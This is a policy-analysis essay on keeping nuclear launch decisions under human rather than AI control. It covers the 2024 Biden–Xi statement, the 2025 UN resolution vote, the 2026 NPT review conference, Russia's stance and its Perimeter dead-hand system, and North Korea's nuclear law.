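One reason was probably that the request came from Washington. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China's diplomacy still aimed to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. He added that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically loaded and without objective meaning. This may explain why the ministry's main readout omitted the sentence containing "responsible", although the spokesperson's account includes the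 word. China also uses the word in its own papers, so it seems to object to Washington defining it. The 2022 position paper opposes "exclusive groups" in technology, and a declaration that American officials had drafted and then circulated for signature would look like one to Beijing.

Russia was another obstacle. The Asialink article argues that China generally distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing with Washington on this point, Beijing would show some distance from Moscow.

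China's nuclear doctrine gave it reasons both to refuse and to agree. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. An American promise that a human will decide does little to reassure China, since that human could still decide to strike first. Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group had pointed to this obstacle months before Lima. But the same doctrine makes it easy for China to keep humans in control, because a country that plans only to retaliate, and expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, doesn't have to decide within minutes.

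Centralized command may also help explain China's support for human control over nuclear launches. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. Mennesson and Harjani, in a 2025 commentary for RSIS, describe the centralization of power around Xi as a key trend of recent years. Leaders who work so hard to keep the armed forces under their personal authority have little reason to let a machine order a nuclear launch. This explanation is inferred from what is known of the system in general, and no Chinese official has offered it.

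The argument from no first use depends on China's weapons surviving a first strike, and Chinese analysts worry that they might not. According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, they fear that American AI could sort through surveillance data to locate Chinese launchers on land and at sea, that long-range conventional or nuclear weapons could destroy them, and that better missile defenses could stop any remaining missiles. Jiang adds that a cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command. A government with these fears has the most to gain from an automatic system that would retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Xi has rejected such a system, at least on paper, which makes the Chinese statement more meaningful than one from a country with a large and secure arsenal.

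The same fears help explain why the text is so narrow. Su and Yuan point out that China's 2015 defense white paper called for better early warning, command and control, and rapid response for its nuclear forces, and they found Chinese research on using AI for all of these. One Chinese analysis they quote lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analyzing intelligence and supporting decisions, improving command systems, and building more autonomous launchers. This research does not establish what China has built, but a promise covering every action critical to informing a decision could have restricted much of the work it describes. The Lima sentence does not restrict that work. It also does not restrict American surveillance, the threat Chinese analysts write about most.

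None of this explains the timing, because China had the same doctrine and chain of command in November 2023, when it did not agree. The November 2024 text was purely bilateral, and it was probably narrower than the earlier proposal, if the newspaper report that the proposed ban extended to drones was right. Beijing also wanted calm during the change of administration. According to the ministry's readout, both sides were ready to "ensure a smooth transition" of the relationship, and Xi insisted that the two countries treat each other as equals. A sentence that the two presidents issued on equal terms fits this better than an invitation to sign a document that Washington and its allies had already written. Sullivan declined to explain China's decision, and Beijing has not explained it so far.

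### Chinese policy since Lima

China has kept the principle and added few details. Mennesson and Harjani note that its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses. They found that American policy did not mention AI in nuclear command either, and could not tell whether the omission reflected inattention or a wish to stay ambiguous.

In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first general white paper on arms control in twenty years. It restated China's policy of no first use and treated military AI, like outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs international rules. The emphasis on no first use is consistent with Beijing's older objection, since China prefers a limit on when a country may use nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima sentence covers only who makes that decision.

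China's nuclear arsenal is also growing. RSIS cited estimates of about 500 warheads in January 2024 and about 600 in October 2025, still far below the American and Russian totals. Yuan reports that the Chinese military is putting more effort into AI for command and control, especially software that supports commanders' decisions, and into tracking moving targets. He describes Chinese interest in such uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. China can expand its arsenal and use AI in these ways without breaking the Lima promise.

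Some Chinese scholars want their government to go further. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Xiao Qian, calls for the two countries to define and mutually recognize red lines for national security, starting with a technical discussion that ranks the risks. Xiao, a deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the track II dialogue, told the Brookings audience that experts should do such research while governments are not ready to. As a precedent, Xiao cited the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

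### Is the statement worth anything?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the statement in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) but warned that it was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that there is no simple way to verify the promise, and that accidental nuclear war could become more likely even if both governments kept it perfectly. They would prefer a method used to regulate nuclear power plants, in which engineers estimate the probability of an accident and must keep it below a fixed limit. As an example, they suggest keeping the yearly risk of accidental launch below one in ten million.

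The method is to follow an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a nonexistent attack once in a hundred years. Backup systems miss the error one time in a hundred, warning officers also miss it one time in a hundred, and a leader who receives the false report orders a launch one time in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch order is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in ten million. Now suppose that the officers come to trust the software and miss half of its errors. The risk becomes fifty times higher, or one in 200,000, but both cases satisfy the Lima sentence because a human still makes the decision.

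The example makes Saltini and Pan's point about human control hard to dispute, but their alternative has its own problems. Engineers can test how often a valve sticks, but nobody has good data on how often a leader believes a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that such estimates handle human behavior poorly. Verification would also be harder. To check a number, China and the United States would have to show each other the designs of their command systems, which both keep secret, so they could end up with two promises that can't be verified.

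Defenders of the statement mostly point to its diplomatic value. The Asialink article, as published by Arab News, calls the sentence significant because it showed that the two leading AI powers can manage risks together. Meserole told the Brookings audience that nuclear norms had begun between two powers and then spread, and that he hoped AI norms would do the same. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* judged that the statement had helped ease fears that the major nuclear powers might automate launch, and proposed widening the discussion to other military uses of AI.

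The sentence may also restrain officials within China because Xi personally endorsed it. An officer or engineer there who proposed an automatic launch system would have to contradict him. In a system this centralized, that could be a stronger restraint than a law, but it lasts only as long as Xi holds to it, and outsiders could not easily tell if he changed his mind.

The skeptics seem right that the statement did little to make either arsenal safer. Sullivan had conceded as much when he said there was no imminent danger for it to remove. But the statement is still evidence of China's position, which Beijing had avoided stating until then, and the skeptics' argument does not settle whether it made later agreements easier. In October 2025, Mennesson and Harjani thought any further step was unlikely in the short term, given relations between the two countries and the Trump administration's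 dislike of multilateral talks. Seven months later, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to open a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

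## The 2025 UN resolution and the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

By the end of 2024 governments had made several statements on human control, each with its own wording and supporters. Governments then tried twice to get a single text accepted much more widely. In 2025 Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the nuclear-armed states. The Assembly adopted the resolution without the support of any of them. In spring 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty considered a reference to human control at their review conference, where the final document needs everyone's consent. The reference was dropped from the draft before the negotiations failed over other disputes, chiefly Iran.

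### What Mexico proposed

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted a draft resolution in October. The United Nations' record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Ten more countries joined later, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons had been wary of the American nuclear clause in 2023 because they feared seeming to condone nuclear use.

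Mexico's text deals with that fear by treating human control as a temporary measure. Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The next two paragraphs repeat the phrase about elimination, and the preamble adds that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe's delegate said the country had voted in favor "not as a license for any use or threat of use", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

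The resolution's second operative paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other governments about these policies, voluntarily and without harm to national security. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. The fourth and last puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

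The resolution uses the verb "demands" but is not legally binding, and Mexico assured other delegations that it would cost nothing and create no new body. Its request to publish and "operationalize" a policy is still new. Earlier pledges say that humans will keep control, but no government has explained in any detail how its command system ensures this. The resolution is less clear about which states the request covers. Its first paragraph applies to every nuclear arsenal, while the second refers to "nuclear-weapon states", which under the NPT means only the P5.

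The preamble quotes the Lima sentence and urges other countries to make similar declarations. It also quotes the 2022 clause on "informing and executing" decisions, but attributes it only to France and Britain, although the United States had signed the same paper. The drafters may have thought one mention of the United States was enough. All three governments repeated the clause on the day of the committee vote, so the omission did not reflect an American retreat.

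### The vote and the Western explanation

The Assembly's First Committee, where all members debate disarmament before the formal vote, approved the draft on October 31, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

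Delegations also voted separately on two paragraphs. In the full Assembly, seven states opposed a preamble paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, and eight opposed returning to the subject in 2026, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. There was no separate vote on the resolution's central sentence, which demands human control, so a state that voted against the whole text may not have objected to that sentence.

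After the committee vote, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the only reason the three governments gave for their opposition was that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also restated their commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

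The complaint is partly justified, because the resolution mentions benefits mainly for disarmament, where AI might help with verification and transparency. It does not mention that AI might reduce false alarms or make communications more reliable, two of the uses that attract nuclear planners. But the complaint cannot fully explain a vote against the resolution, because other governments shared it and did not vote against. Australia told the committee that the text would have benefited from more balance, but still supported it as a "demand signal" for human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and also voted yes. Japan abstained because the text lacked balance between risks and opportunities.

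Russia gave different reasons. It argued mainly that the initiative was premature while states had not agreed on a definition of AI or human control, and that the nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

### Why oppose a promise already made?

Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own promises with approval. Their short explanation is consistent with several motives.

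The most convincing of these reasons is the scope of the resolution's demand. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, and the 2022 pledge covers only the actions that each government considers "critical", but the resolution covers entire command, control and communications systems. For example, software that reroutes a message around a damaged link might be outside the 2022 pledge because it doesn't affect the message's content, but the resolution covers it.

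The resolution's requirements for those systems are vaguer. "Oversight" could mean only having a human "on the loop". On that reading, the United States could comply with the resolution while automating more of its warning system than its own 2022 posture review seemed to allow. Switzerland's delegate noticed this vagueness and regretted that the text does not consider what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. A government could have voted for the resolution and interpreted it loosely, but critics who read it strictly could then have pointed to its vote.

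This motive also fits the reason the three governments gave, which was that the text left out benefits. Those benefits are easiest to find in warning, analysis and communications, which the resolution covers without qualification. But the governments did not say that scope was the problem, so this motive is an inference.

The disarmament language may have made a yes vote less attractive, but it looks like a weaker explanation. All three governments say they share the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and the resolution does not mention the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that they reject. They were also open about such objections elsewhere. In the same statement, they criticized five other nuclear resolutions, identified by number, for wording that they said was incompatible with their security and misrepresented the balance of obligations in the NPT.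 Mexico's resolution was not among the five.

The nuclear-armed states may also have wanted to stop other countries from writing rules for nuclear forces. In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, Mennesson and Harjani argue that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against this. The First Committee debate offers some support for this view. France, Britain and the United States insisted that the prohibition treaty does not contribute to customary international law, which can bind states through general practice and acceptance even if they never signed a treaty. Israel and Pakistan said much the same. These statements were about a different text, but governments that watch so closely for new legal obligations had reason to be careful with an Assembly "demand" about their command systems.

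The forum mattered too, probably more because non-nuclear states could outvote the nuclear powers in the General Assembly than because they took part. The United States, Britain and France had offered their 2022 clause to an NPT conference, where nearly all members lack nuclear weapons. But an NPT conference works by consensus, so the three could have blocked any change they disliked, while in the Assembly they could only vote no.

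Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Trump administration also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. That fear may have hardened the American position on Mexico's text, but it does not explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the wider resolution. Their votes also make it doubtful that the Biden administration would have supported Mexico's text, although it had sought the Lima statement.

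Some supporters felt that Mexico had already conceded a great deal in the hope of wider agreement. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that the text "had to give up on a considerable portion" of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. The concessions may have helped with countries such as Switzerland, which praised the changes, but they persuaded none of the nine nuclear-armed states to support the resolution.

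### China, India and Pakistan

China had more reason than most states to support the resolution, which quotes its joint affirmation with the United States and asks others to follow, but it abstained. According to Mennesson and Harjani, its reasons resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states. China's comments on a Japanese resolution in the same debate suggest another objection. Its delegate opposed turning nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and argued that each country should choose measures that suit its own forces and circumstances. Mexico's request for published doctrines is voluntary, but it is a step toward the kind of standard China opposed.

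India explained its abstention on November 3, 2025. Its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises questions. But India thought the subject needed more discussion because states do not agree on what the main concepts mean. It also believed that AI could improve command systems and did not want to stigmatize a whole technology.

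India's statement, like the Lima one, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. India spoke for itself and did not tie the statement to what China or Pakistan might do. Those rivals could quote it back if Indian policy changes, but it gives them no way to verify that India is following it.

Pakistan's position is harder to reconcile with its vote. It had accepted the Seoul blueprint's broader wording in September 2024. A year later, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). The next month, its delegation warned the First Committee that AI-enabled weapons, particularly those without such control, "heighten nuclear risks" and make miscalculation more likely.

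Pakistan nevertheless abstained on Mexico's text. RSIS attributes the abstention to Pakistan's objections that the resolution neglected dangers outside nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they disclose about them. A text that met both objections would be broader and more flexible. The objections are compatible if Pakistan is worried mainly about other countries' weapons. A smaller nuclear power can fear that AI-enabled conventional weapons will threaten its forces and also prefer not to disclose how it commands them. Pakistan's warning in October fits this reading, because it concerned AI-enabled weapon systems generally and the speed they bring to war.

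None of the three abstainers rejected human control of the launch decision, and India affirmed it when explaining why it would not support the resolution. Abstaining allowed each country to withhold support from the text without appearing to oppose the principle. The six nuclear-armed states that voted against the resolution accepted the risk of appearing to oppose it.

### Where the countries divided

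Democracies and autocracies voted together both for and against the resolution, and some of each abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and Argentina voted against it with Russia and North Korea. India and Japan abstained, as did China. Mexico, Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand voted for it, as did Egypt, Iran and Zimbabwe. Iran's delegate praised the resolution for insisting that nuclear decision-making "must never be delegated to autonomous systems", a principle few officials in Washington would dispute.

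Whether a country has nuclear weapons predicts its vote much better. Of the nine countries that have them, six voted against the resolution and three abstained. Of the other 162 countries that took part in the final vote, 118 (73 percent) voted in favor, three voted against, and 41 abstained. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, also describes this divide as a limit on the resolution, along with rivalry between the nuclear powers and their uneven commitments.

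Those 41 abstentions show that countries' votes did not depend only on whether they had nuclear weapons. Japan has none but relies on American ones for protection, and it said that progress on disarmament requires engagement with the countries that have them. A country in that position may hesitate to support a text that the United States opposes. But Australia also relies on American protection and voted yes, so allies had some freedom in how they voted.

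In their explanations of vote, the three Western states and India repeated their positions on human control even as they declined to support the resolution. They were willing to state the principle in their own words, but not to accept a version that other countries had written, that covered more of their command systems and that asked them to explain how they apply it. For these four states, at least, it is too simple to read the result as evidence that the earlier pledges were empty, even though a government that means to keep humans in control should have little trouble voting for a demand that it do so. The resolution sets a standard that most of the world supports, but the countries able to violate it have not agreed to it.

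### The reference that vanished from the NPT draft

The NPT review conference met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. A final document would have carried different weight from the resolution, because the P5 would have had to accept it. Under the consensus rule, however, any single government could block it. It would also have covered only some of the nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan are outside the treaty and told the First Committee in 2025 that they would not join, at least on the terms offered. Israel has never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

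The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had to turn the members' views into a text that nobody would block. His first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures to reduce the risks that new technologies pose to nuclear forces, including interference with communications and command systems. Both passages were gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That revision instead had fuller language on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces, and discussions about the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

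The UN account compares only the first draft with the fourth revision and does not identify who wanted the reference removed. The new emphasis on benefits resembles what the United States, Britain and France had asked for in October, but Japan and Australia had asked for something similar, so the wording is not enough to establish who was behind the change. The American delegate said at the end that his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, which shows that the United States would accept a text without the reference, but not that it had opposed including it.

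The reference was also one of many passages that Do's revisions removed or weakened. Others covered the urgency of disarmament, the growth and modernization of arsenals, no first use, a successor to New START (the treaty that had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces), and moratoriums on producing nuclear material for weapons, which China has resisted. The revisions also removed a passage on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. Each of the P5 had reason to welcome at least one of these changes. When a president makes so many cuts, a sentence may go because one government refuses to accept it, or because the president trades it away to save another. The disappearance of the reference is therefore poor evidence that any particular country had turned against human control.

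The principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" stayed in the text through all the cuts. The P5 had jointly declared that principle in January 2022, but they had made no such joint declaration about human control.

The conference then failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Its members could not agree on how to describe Iran's nuclear program and the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Do had replaced long passages on these subjects with a single paragraph, which was still in brackets to mark disagreement. It stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". Iran answered that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it and were now misusing the conference. Do decided not to put the document forward for adoption.

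This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. An agreement on Iran would have allowed the conference to adopt a final document, but the fourth revision of that document contained no commitment to human control. The next review conference is due in 2031.

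## Russia's separate position, and launch systems meant to outlive the leader

Russia is the only P5 state that has not joined another government in affirming human control over nuclear launch. It affirmed the principle by itself in 2026, in its national report to the NPT review conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article, quotes the passage at length. Russia states that under its doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and that it continuously "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field. It adds that this approach remains "an absolute constant" despite technological progress.

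The article's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. In October 2025, Su and colleagues still counted Russia among the nuclear-armed states with no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia published an advance version of its report on March 2, 2026, eight weeks before the conference opened, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

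Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the Lima sentence, since it could include early warning and alert levels as well as the decision to launch. But "decisive" leaves a gap similar to that left by "critical" in the Western pledge, because Russia can give software any work it does not consider decisive. Translations also differ. The Arms Control Association uses a version in which human judgment plays "a decisive role" and the leadership exercises "strict oversight", where the newsletter has "strict control". In both versions Russia describes what it already does, although "absolute constant" comes close to a promise.

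Elsewhere in the report, Russia states that control over its nuclear weapons is "centralized in all cases" and that it does not transfer this control to anyone. It was responding to doubts about the weapons it has stationed in Belarus, whose president has made statements that are hard to reconcile with exclusive Russian control. Read literally, "all cases" also includes a war in which Russia's leaders are already dead. In that case, Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker.

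### Human control on Russia's terms

Russia set out its general position on military AI in a submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, and returned to the subject in a working paper in June 2026. Neither document mentions nuclear weapons, but together they are the most detailed official account of what Russia means by human control.

In its 2025 submission, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". It holds people responsible for their decisions to use force, and it wants the official who orders the use of such a weapon to know how it works. But it would let each government choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. The forms it accepts include greater reliability, limits on targets and on the area and duration of use, realistic testing, trained operators, and supervision of manufacturing.

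In an especially permissive passage, Russia says these weapons should allow for intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". People might run that upper-level system, but the submission does not require it, so one machine could supervise another. Russia also recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission, which would put a human on the loop.

Russia rejects many of the terms other governments use to discuss human control, including "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement", arguing that they have no general relation to law and politicize the discussion. It has a point about vagueness, since American and Chinese experts could not agree on one definition of human control after five years of talks. But Russia uses some of the disputed vocabulary itself. Its working paper (Russian Federation, 2026) calls "reliability"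 too subjective a concept for the international talks, then lists greater reliability first among its own ways to maintain human control. Russia seems to accept reliability as an aim but not as a standard by which other governments could judge its weapons.

If Russia applied these ideas to its nuclear forces, it could automate a great deal. The submission lists using AI to gather and process information for military decisions as a way to reduce risk, while many Western experts consider this a danger in the nuclear field. The line in the NPT report is stricter, because a well-tested component might count as human control under the submission but would not be human judgment. Russia has not explained how it reconciles the two documents.

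### Declining a text and rejecting a principle

Russia had no real chance to endorse most of the texts it has not joined. The Western paper of 2022 accused Russia of reckless nuclear actions. The Lima statement was an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to the first summit on military AI in 2023. But an American official publicly asked Russia in May 2024 to match the Western commitment, and Russia made no comparable statement for almost two years.

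Russia's clearest refusal was its vote against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. RSIS notes that Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states (the P5) to discuss the subject first. Yet *Messages from Moscow* points out that Russia, in its NPT report, declines to work on reducing nuclear risks through that group. The European Leadership Network commentary, by the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, also finds that Russia has been reluctant to engage deeply in the P5's talks on this subject. These positions leave no obvious forum in which Russia would currently negotiate a joint text.

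None of this means Russia rejects human control. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping people at the center of nuclear decisions, and this seems to match Russian military thinking for the near term. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey that draws on Russian military journals, offers some evidence about practice. It quotes an account of early warning in which radars and command posts could establish that they had detected a launch, but personnel had the final say on whether the detection was valid, after analyzing the missile's flight in detail. That would satisfy even the "informing" part of the Western pledge, at least for that one step.

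Russia has therefore affirmed the principle but rejected the one widely supported text that came to a vote, and it reserves the right to decide what the principle requires.

### Why Russia stays outside

Russia's own explanation of its position comes closest to blaming the collapse of arms control. In the NPT report, Russia argues that neither disarmament nor nuclear risk reduction can be separated from the wider political and military situation. New START expired in February 2026. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* recounts that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Sokov writes that Washington rejected the offer. During the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones have also struck Russia's nuclear forces directly, hitting heavy bombers and early-warning radars.

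Bad relations explain why Russia and the United States have no joint statement, but they don't explain well why Russia stayed silent for so long, because a country can affirm human control on its own. Russia also ended its silence at a very bad moment for arms control, a month after New START expired. It still supports some forms of cooperation, including crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. In 2024 a Eurasia Group analyst suggested that Russia might be holding back its assurance to trade in a wider negotiation. That looks less likely now that Russia has given the assurance without getting anything in return, although it could still bargain over a joint or binding version.

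The documents most directly support another explanation, that Russia distrusts norms written by Western governments. In the 2026 working paper, Russia argues that standards of "responsible" military AI would leave the countries that write them with "complete freedom of action" while holding back technology in "undesirable" countries. It also complains that a small group works out rules at the summits on military AI and then imposes them on everyone else. China dislikes the word "responsible" too, but it still agreed with Biden on a sentence that the two governments issued as equals. Distrust also does little to explain Russia's vote against the UN resolution, because Mexico wrote it, Russia's ally Kazakhstan was one of the original sponsors, and the United States, Britain and France also voted against it.

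Russia may also want to keep its freedom of action. *Russia Concerned About Upcoming NPT Review* (Davis, 2026) reports that before the conference Russia warned against "politicized" agendas that could limit that freedom. *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership* (Baev, 2026), which the US European Command funded, argues that Russia turned to its arsenal for political leverage after failing to win in Ukraine, while China found it useful to present itself as a force for restraint. It cites accounts that in November 2022, when Ukrainian forces had besieged Russian troops in the Kherson region, signals from Beijing reinforced American warnings against using nuclear weapons. If this is right, China had more to gain from the Lima statement than Russia would have had from a similar one.

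But a promise that a person will decide hardly restricts a leader who makes nuclear threats. The threats may even be more frightening if one man can carry them out. An outside definition of human control would restrict him, as would an obligation to show how his command system works, and Russia resists these most consistently. It wants to set the forms of control nationally, and in the NPT report it denies that "automatically increasing transparency" is a fail-safe way to reduce risk. The wish for freedom of action therefore explains Russia's hostility to definitions and disclosure better than it explains Russia's slowness to affirm the principle of human control.

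Finally, Russia may have avoided joint texts to protect automated systems it already has. In its 2025 submission, Russia asks other states not to put existing "highly automated" military systems into a special category that needs immediate restrictions. The request seems to concern conventional weapons, because Russia defends these systems as accurate and able to comply with the laws of war. No Russian official appears to have cited Perimeter as a reason for staying out of a joint text. Whether such a text would make Perimeter an embarrassment for Russia depends on how the system works.

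### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union put Perimeter, also known as Mertvaya Ruka (Dead Hand), into service in 1985 to make sure it could retaliate after a decapitation strike. Experts on the Russian military have written about the system since the early 1990s, but the Russian government has never published a technical description. Much of the detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel in the Soviet missile forces, whom the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The other main account is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Hoffman also interviewed Yarynich, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

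Perimeter does nothing until someone switches it on. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's description, in which a "higher authority" that feared a nuclear attack would give a "permission sanction" in advance. Duty officers would then hurry to globe-shaped concrete bunkers deep underground. Thompson and Hoffman agree on this activation step, which is among the best documented. The accounts are less clear about who can give the permission, including whether it must be the president or could be a senior general.

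Once switched on, the system checks for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory. Hoffman mentions seismic evidence, and Thompson adds sensors for radiation and air pressure. Nobody outside Russia seems to know how many sensors there are or how many of them must register an explosion.

The system then checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the military's top command body. In Thompson's account, if the links work and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, Perimeter shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If the links are down, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who might be a senior official or a very junior officer.

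At this point people have to act. Hoffman writes that the duty officers "could launch" if all three conditions held: advance permission, evidence of explosions and lost communications. He also reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version with no people in it. The sources differ on how many people the system needs. Hoffman describes several officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, took Thompson's article to mean a single man with a launch button. It is also unclear whether the officers' orders would leave the choice to them or require them to launch once the conditions were met. Newspaper reports summarized by The Moscow Times (2020) describe a system that triggers launches automatically, but this conflicts with the two most detailed accounts.

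The officers would launch command rockets rather than the nuclear missiles themselves. These rockets carry radio transmitters and are kept in silos hardened against nuclear explosions. As they flew across the country, they would send coded launch orders to any surviving weapons. Thompson writes that at this point the machines "will have taken over the war". According to Warrior Maven, the signal goes to ordinary missiles in their silos, which suggests that no local crew would have to turn keys. Submarine and bomber crews would presumably still have to carry out their orders.

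The United States also built command rockets (the Emergency Rocket Communications System) and seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. But it never joined them into a system for automatic retaliation, because it feared an accident.

Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that it was still in place on a lower alert, and the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine". Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, later said that Perimeter was functioning and that Russia had improved it, but Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what he meant by either word. The original command rockets were based on the SS-17 missile, which Russia retired in the 1990s, so a working system must use different rockets. In November 2020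 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was, but it is not clear that he meant Perimeter. There is no public evidence that the system uses machine learning. The version that Thompson and Hoffman describe follows a short list of fixed rules.

### Would Perimeter break the Lima sentence?

Russia never accepted the Lima sentence, so Perimeter cannot formally violate it. Perimeter is still a useful test of what the sentence allows, because it is the closest any country is known to have come to automatic nuclear retaliation.

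If Hoffman's account is right, Perimeter probably satisfies the Lima sentence, because a leader chooses to switch it on and an officer chooses to launch the command rockets. The sentence does not specify which human must decide, so a junior officer in a bunker could be the one. The case is weaker if the officer's orders leave no choice, because control would then rest on the leader's advance permission, given before anyone knew whether an attack would come.

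Perimeter fits less well with the broader Western wording of 2022, because the machine would do nearly all the "informing" of the officers in the bunker. They could probably feel nearby explosions, but they couldn't tell from a dead line to the General Staff whether the leaders had been killed or a cable had failed. Once launched, the command rockets would send launch orders straight to silo missiles, a step that is clearly critical to executing the decision. Defenders could reply that people remain involved because they launch the rockets.

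Perimeter's supporters also argue that it helps prevent accidental war. Without such a system, a leader who receives an unclear warning must either launch quickly or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With it, the leader can switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was false, the system stands down. Thompson points out that explosions on one's own soil are much easier to confirm than distant launches. Yarynich said the reason for having Perimeter was to avoid "a tragic mistake".

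The argument works best if leaders trust the system enough to hold their fire. It also depends on the sensors not mistaking something else for an attack during a crisis, when the system is on and communications may be failing for other reasons. Perimeter requires several conditions to be met at once, which makes a mistaken launch unlikely. But a conventional war that damaged military communications, combined with a single nuclear explosion from an accident or a limited strike, might meet them all, leaving an officer with very little information as the safeguard.

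### North Korea's law and an American proposal

North Korea's published law on nuclear forces policy, which its parliament passed in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. The same article of the law provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The strike's targets include the place where the attack began and the enemy's command. Su and colleagues note that the law also allows nuclear first use.

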